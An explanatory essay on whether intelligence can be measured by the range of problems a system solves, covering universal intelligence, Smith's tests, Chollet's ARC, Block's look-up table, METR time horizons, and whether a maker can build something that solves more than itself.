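# Measuring intelligence by the problems a system can solve, and whether a maker can build something that solves more than itself

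## The two questions and the argument that connects them

Most testers of people, animals and computer programs set problems and count how many the subject solves. This practice suggests the theory that a system's intelligence is simply the range of problems it can solve. It also raises the question of whether people can build a machine that solves more problems than they do. People build devices to solve problems for them, and if building such a device counts as solving the problem, it is hard to see how they could.

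In the simplest case, a person who needs several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and often makes mistakes, builds a calculator that does it immediately and without error. The person types in two numbers and reads off the product. Has the person solved that multiplication? It is natural to answer yes, just as someone who drives to Leeds has travelled to Leeds. It is also natural to say that the calculator is better at arithmetic than its builder. But these two answers are in tension. If the builder gets credit for every product the calculator finds, the builder can do every multiplication the calculator can, and just as fast, so it is unclear what the calculator is better at.

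The puzzle is about as old as mechanical calculators. Blaise Pascal invented an adding machine in 1642 to help his father with the sums he did as a supervisor of taxes in Rouen. Gottfried Leibniz, who showed the Royal Society a wooden model of a more ambitious machine in 1673, remarked that excellent men should not waste their time on calculation when any peasant with a machine could do it just as accurately. Leibniz credited the calculation to the peasant, but it could equally be credited to the machine or to Leibniz himself.

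### Problems, ranges and makers

For both questions, a *problem* is a task with a standard for judging an answer or outcome as right or wrong, or as better or worse. Multiplication is a problem in this sense, and a vaguer task becomes one once someone sets a standard for it. In *What is intelligence?*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2011) gives the example of telling a story that makes Fred laugh. "Be funny" is too vague to judge, but an observer can tell whether Fred laughs. To *solve* a problem is to produce an answer or outcome that meets the standard.

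A system's *range* is the set of problems it can solve under stated limits of time, memory and outside help. Omohundro likewise defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources", reasoning that many tasks which seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. For example, a program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, but we would learn little about its intelligence from that.

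The *universal machine* shows how much the limits matter. It can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. An adding machine is not universal, because its wheels fix the one job it does. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that digital computers are universal. Any machine that moves in separate steps from one definite state to another follows a table that gives the next state for each state and input. A programmer can write this table into a computer's memory, and the computer can then mimic the machine by looking up each step and carrying it out. All universal machines can therefore compute the same things if nobody limits their time and memory, though there are questions about the behaviour of programs that no machine can settle in general. A person with a pencil and endless paper and patience can follow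 such a table too. Without limits, then, the builder of the calculator could already multiply whatever the calculator can, and a cheap laptop could compute the same things as a supercomputer.

A *maker* is the person, group or machine that builds something, and an *artefact* is the thing it builds. A *tool* is anything outside a system that the system uses to solve a problem. Because a tool can change what its user can do, each user has an *unaided range* without the device under discussion and an *aided range* with it. Under a limit of one second per problem, eight-digit products are outside the unaided range of the calculator's builder but inside the aided range.

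### What people have meant by intelligence

The *range view* holds that intelligence is the range of problems a system can solve, or that testers should measure it by that range. This is one of many definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. The table below shows how many of the 71 contain each word or a closely related one, such as "learning" or "adaptive".

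| Word | Collective (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) | All (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| adapt | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| goal | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| problem | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

About one definition in seven mentions problems, and only two of those ten define intelligence as problem solving alone. The psychologist W. V. Bingham wrote of an organism's ability to solve new problems, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky of "the ability to solve hard problems". The psychologist Howard Gardner's definition includes creating valued products as well as solving problems. Under this definition, the builder of a calculator shows intelligence by building it, regardless of whether the builder or the calculator is credited with solving the sums.

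Counting words is crude and probably understates support for the range view. H. Masum, an AI researcher in the collection, wrote of "doing well at a broad range of tasks", which is nearly the range view without the word "problem". Reaching a goal also counts as solving a problem in the sense above, because a goal supplies a standard of success. Legg and Hutter summarized their whole collection as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which includes breadth.

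Learning and adaptation fit less well with measuring intelligence by problems solved, because they concern how a system becomes able to do things. A calculator solves many problems without learning anything. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already implies both, since a system needs them to succeed across many environments. Other definitions name them explicitly. According to the historical notes of Wolfram Science, twentieth-century psychologists at first tended to define intelligence in terms of learning or problem solving, and later more often in terms of adaptation to complex environments.

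### The argument in five steps

The range view, together with a generous rule about credit, yields an argument that nobody can build anything more intelligent than themselves:

1. Intelligence is the range of problems a system can solve (the range view).
2. A problem that someone solves by using a tool counts as solved by that user (*tool credit*).
3. Making a device that solves a problem also counts as solving it (*maker's credit*).
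4. So whatever problems an artefact solves, its maker has solved.
5. So no artefact has a greater range than its maker (the *ceiling claim*), and by step 1 none is more intelligent.

Let *A* be the set of problems the artefact can solve and *M* the set its maker can solve. Maker's credit puts every member of *A* into *M*, so *A* ⊆ *M*. On the range view, it follows that the artefact cannot be more intelligent than its maker. The two can tie, but the maker is more intelligent if it can solve even one problem that the artefact cannot. The builder of a calculator, for example, can presumably also tie a shoelace, and so is more intelligent than the calculator.

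The conclusion needs only the range view and maker's credit, but tool credit makes the argument persuasive. Anyone who agrees that a person with a calculator has done the sum already counts a device's work as a person's, and it then seems a small step to credit the person who built the device. However, the user and the builder can be different people. If the builder sells the calculator and never touches it again, the customer who multiplies with it gets tool credit, the builder gets maker's credit, and the calculator has some claim of its own, so a single multiplication has three solvers.

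The five steps are a reconstruction, and no founding text is known. The closest early version is in a paper by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) proposes building a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. Ashby took solving a problem to be essentially selecting an acceptable answer from a set of possible ones. He imagined a critic who thinks the project hopeless because a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby called this argument "clearly plausible", but answered that a small selection by the designer can bring about a much larger one by the machine.

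Ashby's critic argues for the ceiling in a slightly different way. The critic is worried about where a device's abilities could come from, whereas maker's credit is a rule about who has solved what. A person could accept either without the other. The critic's worry probably has the wider appeal. Kevin Kelly's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, in The Technium, traces it to everyday experience of made things. Puppets do not breathe, statues do not reproduce, and most creations lack the full capabilities of their makers, so it feels as though something must always be lost in the making.

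### What machines do that their builders cannot

The ceiling claim conflicts with the observation that machines do things their builders cannot. Turing noted that a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Kelly's essay on The Technium makes the same comparison, noting that schoolchildren use calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than the children will ever be, and that hardly anyone finds this odd. The editors who later reprinted Ashby's paper treated it as historical fact that computers outplay the people who program them.

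Recent cases go far beyond arithmetic. In October 2026 an internal Claude model at the AI company Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the *n* variables of a certain kind of logical formula makes the formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm disproves it by running in time 2^o(n)^, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm with "no human input" and that the company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

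A month later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

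In its announcement, Anthropic named the model as the discoverer of the 3-SAT algorithm. In theirs, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote of "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him, which looks much like crediting a person for work done with a tool. Part of the difference may be that Alpöge took part in the search for the proof, while nobody at Anthropic took part in the search for the algorithm. Still, mathematicians evidently have no fixed rule for such cases.

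These cases alone do not refute the five steps either. Someone who accepts maker's credit can grant every fact about the 3-SAT algorithm and still reply that Anthropic's staff found it by building the system that found it. More examples of clever machines will not persuade such a person, because the disagreement is about the steps.

### Where the camps part

Some researchers reject step 1. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he observes that computers have solved many problems better than any human can, yet people still feel that computers are not intelligent, so they must lack something other than the ability to solve problems. On this view, whether the ceiling claim is true of the range of problems a system can solve doesn't settle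 whether a maker can build something more intelligent than itself.

Others accept the range view but don't credit a person with what a tool solves. They hold that the person with the calculator has obtained the product without solving the multiplication, and that only the problems a person can solve unaided belong to that person's range. Their opponents can point out that people have long counted tool use as a sign of a creature's intelligence. Wolfram Science lists it among the criteria that people have applied to animals. But crediting a user with everything a tool does is a much stronger claim than counting an ape's use of a stick in its favour.

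One can also keep tool credit and refuse maker's credit. On this view, building a multiplying machine and multiplying two numbers are different problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Ashby told readers to keep "our problem", designing and building the machine, separate from the problem the machine has to solve. He granted that the designer has "in a sense" selected whatever the machine finally selects, but denied that this limits the machine's powers of selection to those of the designer.

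That last position is close to the view of people who accept the first four steps but object to the fifth. If the maker's range includes everything the artefact solves, it measures what the maker can solve with the artefact's help. Without the calculator, its builder may still fall well short of what it can do. Whether this defeats the ceiling claim depends on what "more problems" means.

Finally, some people defend a ceiling without relying on steps 2 and 3. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) considers a machine that designs another machine. The designer would presumably know the new machine's code and know that its mathematical beliefs are true. Alexander argues that the new machine must therefore be less intelligent than its designer, on a measure based on mathematical knowledge. The logician Kurt Gödel had already remarked that a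 creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures, because they have only the properties it gave them. Refuting maker's credit would not refute Alexander's argument.

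## The case for measuring intelligence by the range of problems solved

People who hold the range view start from what a tester can observe. Nobody can see a person's or a dog's intelligence directly, but anyone can set a problem and check the answer. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, allow that a system with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

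The range view also applies to very different kinds of subject. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it means little for a machine that may be thousands of times better or worse than any person. A problem has the same standard of success whoever attempts it, and the subject doesn't need language. Experimenters cannot tell a rat what they want, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing, and Legg and Hutter propose testing machines with rewards too. Such tests can still be unfair, because rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, and a purely visual test would underrate them. The obvious remedy under the range view is to add problems of the neglected kind.

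Finally, the range view needs no theory of how minds work. A statement signed by 52 experts described intelligence as a general capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as success in many environments and these capacities as its causes. Another system might succeed using capacities that people lack. The AI researcher R. R. Gudwin wanted to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour. Legg and Hutter reply that if a system performs well across a wide range of environments, its internal workings don't matter. This claim is the most disputed part of the case, because it would make a gigantic look-up table of answers count as intelligent.

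Turing's imitation game, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, also relies on behaviour alone. The mathematician Warren Smith lists its defects in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006). Although passing may prove intelligence, failing doesn't disprove it, because an intelligent foreigner who didn't share the judges' language would probably fail. The game also gives no numerical score and needs intelligent people to run it. Setting problems with checkable answers avoids all of these difficulties.

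### Smith's definition and the dispute about limits

Smith's own test uses one program, the problem generator, to produce an endless series of problems and another, the solution checker, to score the answers. The generator may pass secret information about each problem to the checker. For example, the generator might scramble a Rubik's cube with *D* random moves. An answer that restores the cube in *M* moves scores 12*D*/(1 + *M*), rounded up, and any other answer scores zero. Undoing a ten-move scramble in ten moves scores 11, and undoing it in 39 moves scores 3. Nobody tells the subject the rules or teaches it a language, so it has to work out from examples and scores what a good answer is.

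Each pairing of a generator with a checker is a different test. Smith counts one subject as more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it scores at least as well on every test under consideration and better on some. The tests contain only problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers a program can check quickly, even if finding them is hard. Smith therefore leaves out composing a good tune, which people have to judge, and would presumably leave out Omohundro's example of a story that makes Fred laugh, which Fred would have to judge.

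Omohundro and Smith require an intelligent system to work within limited resources. Legg and Hutter call such a requirement either superfluous or wrong. They argue that every real system has limited resources, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

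The rat example is a good argument against scoring intelligence per gram of brain, but not against time limits, because a tester can give the rat and the human the same hour without awarding a bonus for a small brain. Without time limits, the brute-force chess program would again count as a perfect player.

### Why testers cannot simply count problems

The number of problems a system can solve depends on how finely someone divides them. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs to multiply. A basic calculator solves quadrillions of problems if each product counts as one, but perhaps only four if multiplication counts as a single problem, alongside addition, subtraction and division.

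Comparing systems by how many problems they solve is even harder when the sets of solved problems are infinite. Suppose we number all problems 1, 2, 3 and so on. One system solves every second problem (2, 4, 6, ...) and another solves every fourth (4, 8, 12, ...). We can pair 2 with 4, 4 with 8, 6 with 12, and so on, without leaving any out. By the usual mathematical standard, the two systems therefore solve equally many problems, even though the first solves every problem the second does and infinitely many more.

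Comparing the share of the list that each system solves is unreliable, because the share depends on the order of the problems. In the original order, one system solves half of the list and the other a quarter. The same problems can be reordered so that three multiples of four come first, then one other problem, then three more multiples of four, and so on. The system that solved a quarter of the old list solves three quarters of the new one.

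Smith's ranking avoids counting because it compares two subjects test by test. The argument for the ceiling claim also avoids counting, because one set of problems can contain another even if both are infinite. But most pairs go unranked. For instance, without maker's credit, the calculator and its builder each solve problems the other can't. To say that one of them solves more, we would have to decide how much each problem matters.

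### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

If there are infinitely many problems, they cannot all count equally, though that might seem fairest. Any equal weight above zero makes the total weight infinite, and a weight of zero makes the total zero.

Equal weights are possible for a finite set of problems, but for problems of learning they can make every algorithm no better on average than random guessing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version of this result for classification, in which an algorithm sees some labelled items and guesses the labels of the rest. If every possible way of labelling the items has the same weight, every algorithm has an average error of (*k* − 1)/*k* on the items it has not seen, where *k* is the number of possible labels.

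Suppose, for example, that the sky is either blue or green on each of three days, and a forecaster sees the first two days and predicts the third. Predicting the same color as the day before is right in four of the eight possible sequences, and predicting the opposite color is right in the other four. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even a thousand years of blue skies would not help, because weighting all sequences equally makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as another blue one.

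The theorem assumes that all labellings have equal weight, that only unseen items count, and that every mistake is equally bad. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states a related result for search and optimization: all search algorithms that satisfy certain conditions perform exactly the same on average over all such problems. Lattimore and Hutter note that optimization is more complicated because a searcher's actions affect what it observes next. These theorems concern problems in which the evidence leaves the answer open. They do not apply to a question such as "what is 12 times 12?", which determines its own answer, so a calculator can still be better at multiplication than a coin toss.

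For such problems, though, equal weighting would make every learner equally intelligent, and people often cite the theorems as proof that no general-purpose algorithm can exist. Lattimore and Hutter reject equal weighting because almost all labellings are patternless, and failing to predict a patternless sequence is no more a defect than failing to predict coin tosses. They give simple patterns more weight and prove that some algorithm then beats chance. The algorithm guesses "1" whenever every label so far has been 1. This works because the pattern "always 1" is simple enough to keep a fixed share of the weight however many items there are.

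They call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only an error somewhat below one half when there are enough items. Some unequal but symmetrical weightings still leave all algorithms tied. So a defender of the range view has to argue for particular weights, and whether those weights are any good depends on which problems actually arise in the world.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure is the best-known attempt to supply the weights. In their framework, a problem is an *environment* that repeatedly sends an *agent* an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.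 Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, puzzle or test fits this form.

An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could simulate, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
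- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen universal machine, the *reference machine*.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

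Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. Smith complains that many such questions have several defensible answers and really test the ability to think like the person who wrote them. Smith's remedy is similar to Legg and Hutter's, since it treats the shortest program that fits as the right one.

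The formula weights environments by their complexity, which can differ from their difficulty. An extremely complicated environment could give full reward whatever the agent did. It would be trivially easy, but its long description would give it a tiny weight.

Suppose, for example, that there are just three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and so weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent earns a reward of 1 in each environment it masters and 0 in the others.

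| Agent | Masters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | only the 1-bit environment | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Bob | the 2-bit and 3-bit environments | 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 |

Ann is more intelligent on this measure, though Bob solves twice as many problems. Even if Bob also mastered a 4-bit environment, a 5-bit one and so on, he would never overtake Ann, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... never exceeds 1/2.

Legg and Hutter consider this sort of ranking a virtue. They compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a very basic learner. The learner keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation, and it takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it gets some reward in many simple environments, while Deep Blue gets almost none outside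 the one complex environment of chess. They also remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without help from people.

This is plausible for Deep Blue, but the weighting is extreme. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A machine that settled deep mathematical questions but failed at simple games could therefore score below a maker who was good at the games but could settle none of the questions. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

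Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes *K* in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be right without being practical, and suggest estimating the score by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable related test, the C-Test. It replaces *K* with a computable variant that also counts running time. People or machines taking the test continue sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12.

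### The choice of reference machine

*K* depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes *K* by no more than the length of the translator. But even a ten-bit change in *K* multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. If *K* on a different machine were 3 bits for Ann's environment and 2 bits and 1 bit for the others, Ann would score 0.125 and Bob 0.75.

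Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the reordering can be almost total. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly and that has the highest possible universal intelligence for a given reference machine. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward forever, while any other first action brings full reward forever. Then they choose weights that give this environment almost all the weight. AIXI now scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score very close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

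One reply is that these weights are contrived. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, and proposed allowing only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. Markus Müller tried by having universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over the machines, but no such distribution exists. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard machine would then need justifying.

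Another reply is to give up weights and return to Smith's kind of ranking, in which one subject must do at least as well everywhere. This fails in Legg and Hutter's framework, where Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Whenever two agents eventually act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its choice and punishes the other forever. Smith's tests contain no such traps, because a wrong answer has no effect on the next problem. Legg and Hutter criticize the tests for this, remarking that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". So Smith can compare more subjects, but only by leaving out problems in which actions have lasting consequences.

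The objection is right that we can't determine from mathematics alone which problems matter, but some weightings are still better than others. A weighting under which doing nothing is nearly the best policy is a poor guide to success at anything people care about, so a tester can reject it. Defenders of the range view do have to give up the hope of a single score that is independent of anyone's purposes.

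### How a few problems can stand for many

Psychologists have used selected problems to test people's intelligence for more than a century. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing lengths and counting coins. The results predicted how well the children did at school, which is surprising because schoolwork consists mostly of different problems.

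The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Someone who does well at verbal questions tends to do better than average at reasoning and spatial puzzles. Spearman attributed the shared part to a *general factor*, or *g*. John Carroll's survey of such studies, which Omohundro cites, identified 69 narrow abilities and found that the general factor accounts for 55% of the variance in test scores. A person's results on a small sample of problems therefore help predict how they will do on others, though the remaining 45% of the variance means that someone can still be good at puzzles and bad at spelling.

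The correlations also make the choice of weights matter less, because if people who do better on one kind of problem usually do better on others, many different weightings will put people in roughly the same order. Psychologists have disagreed about how important the general factor is. L. L. Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford 120 categories, and a popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy with more specialized abilities below it. Smith thinks the evidence for *g* is weaker than people generally claim but that the idea is probably roughly correct.

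However, these are correlations among people, and they may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with one algorithm for shape patterns, another for number sequences and another for verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at everything else. When a person answers ten varied questions well, we can expect a good answer to an eleventh, because other people with similar scores have usually answered it well. We don't have that evidence for a machine built to answer those ten. People who test AI therefore need some other way to infer how a system will do on problems outside the test.

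### Ordering problems by difficulty

We can learn little from average scores on AI tests about which problems a system can solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on questions from a well-known American mathematics competition. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the model will solve a particular question, easy or hard, and the figure is a poor predictor of its results on other mathematics tests.

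METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, orders tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to do a task, records how long the successful attempts take, then has AI models attempt the same task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task with little background, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but might take someone who knew the project much less.

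Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) found nearly the same doubling time, 196.5 days, with a revised set of tasks. By March, there were too few tasks left that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do to measure its horizon precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and reported in November that the abilities of public models were still improving rapidly and had become harder to measure.

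A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long as those for 50%, and METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if success is at least 98% likely. Success also depends on the kind of task. The November tests included work that takes judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

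Time horizons are an attractive repair to the range view because they need no reference machine and use a unit anyone can understand. They also give hard problems a large influence on the result, whereas universal intelligence gives complex ones very little. But human time measures difficulty for humans, so a calculator would have an enormous horizon on a set of longer and longer multiplications. The measure works only for a mixture of tasks in which the ones that take people longer are also generally harder for the machine.

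Zhou and colleagues, among them Hernández-Orallo, rate each test question on 18 scales of difficulty instead of one. Each scale measures how much the question demands of one ability or branch of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or understanding of other minds. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers found that its ratings agreed well with people's.

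One of the 18 scales, volume, accounts for a common way of making tests harder. A question that asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only if all ten are right is much harder than one addition, but it takes no more mathematical ability. A separate rating measures how easy the answer is to guess, because weak systems can raise their scores on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

The researchers estimate a system's level on each scale from its results on the rated questions. In their example, a system with levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities will probably fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. For the 15 language models they tested, predictions based on the ratings were more accurate than those of several other methods, especially on kinds of task that the predictor had not seen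 before. The general factor similarly helps predict people's results on new kinds of test, but this method works without assuming that a machine's abilities rise and fall together. Unlike an IQ score, a system's levels also don't depend on which other systems took the test.

The scales also give a finite description of an infinite range of problems. To a first approximation, a system can solve the problems whose demands it meets on every scale. If one system is at least as high as another on all 18 scales, its range includes the other's, and comparing them doesn't require counting or weighting problems. If each is higher on some scale, neither range includes the other, and which solves more again depends on which problems matter most.

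## The case that range is the wrong measure

Universal intelligence, time horizons and scales of difficulty all measure intelligence by the problems a system solves. Some critics object that two systems can solve the same problems and still differ in intelligence, because one looked up answers that the other worked out, or needed a thousand times as much practice. Others would instead measure how well a system predicts, and still others deny that any measure can rank all minds.

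### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers first list every typed conversation of up to an hour that a judge and a machine could have, then keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and types the next line from it.

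Such a machine would pass Turing's imitation game, since the store has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. But it only matches strings of letters. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and credited the intelligence of its replies to the programmers. The example supports what Block calls *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

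Maker's credit looks unusually plausible for Block's table because the programmers approved every reply in advance. The builder of a calculator, by contrast, has never considered most of the products it will compute. So one can agree with Block that the programmers deserve the credit for the table without accepting maker's credit in general.

The usual reply to Block is that the look-up table would be too large to build. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, possible sequences of remarks after 27 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its replies in a more compact way. Range is always measured under stated limits on time and memory, and under any limits a real machine could meet, a look-up table would solve very few problems.

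Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks "intelligent" simply means "able to behave in certain ways", but it has much less force against someone who wants to measure the intelligence of systems that exist. The machine is still awkward for Legg and Hutter, who refuse to limit resources and so would have to call it highly intelligent. That is a good reason to side with Omohundro and Smith in that dispute.

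A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. A defender of the range view might try something similar by setting a wider variety of problems. For instance, the table can explain how to tie a shoelace but cannot tie one. However, a still larger table could list a movement for every possible sequence of camera images, so wider problems don't remove the difficulty unless size is also limited.

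Even on the range view, a tester has reason to care how a system produces its answers. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines a program that decides whom a bank should lend to. It does extremely well on the kind of customer it was trained on, Japanese men aged 25 to 40, but its decisions are almost random when a 50-year-old American applies. A tester who knew how the program worked might have expected this. No test covers every problem, so knowing how a system works helps us estimate how well it will do on problems we haven't tested. This makes the process evidence about intelligence, which is a weaker claim than Block's.

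### Efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet had a different complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If we leave out the weights and the averaging over different ways of training, the formula for a single task comes to roughly this:

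$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives in training. Generalizing is harder the further a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. A system's intelligence is its average over some range of tasks, so range is still part of the definition.

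Suppose two programs start with almost no relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. They are equally intelligent on the range view, but the first is about 100 times as intelligent at that task on Chollet's definition. A calculator scores zero on his definition, however many numbers it can multiply, because its builder supplied the whole method, leaving it nothing to generalize.

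Ashby's critic worried that a machine can do only what its designer made it do. Chollet's formula puts whatever the designer supplied, including training, in the denominator, so a machine gets the most credit for skill it acquired with little help. By this measure, an artefact could solve more problems than its maker and still be less intelligent, if it needed far more training.

Chollet devised the ARC tests (for *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*) to keep the denominator small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The subject has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next, and the puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as how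 to count and what an object is.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of this kind. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games. These come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. They score higher if they use few actions compared with people.

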